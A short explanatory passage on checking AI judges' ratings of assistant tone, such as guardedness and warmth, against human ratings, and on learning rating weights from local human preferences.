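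Descriptions of an assistant's register still need to be checked against human ratings. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), correlations between AI and human ratings of individual replies ranged from .14 for deference to .60 for guardedness. Agreement improved when the researchers averaged ratings over many replies from each model, so an AI judge may be able to tell which of two assistants is more guarded even if it often misjudges a single reply.

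Cao and colleagues also kept the judges' descriptions and learned new weights from existing labels, many of them based on human preferences. This raised average agreement with the labels from 66% to 72%. In tests on four judges, 256 labelled pairs from each dataset were enough to improve agreement. A developer could do something similar for register by having AI judges describe how excited, calm or warm each reply is and learning the weights from local people's choices. Groups that want different things would need separate weights, since otherwise the majority's taste would again decide the result for everyone.
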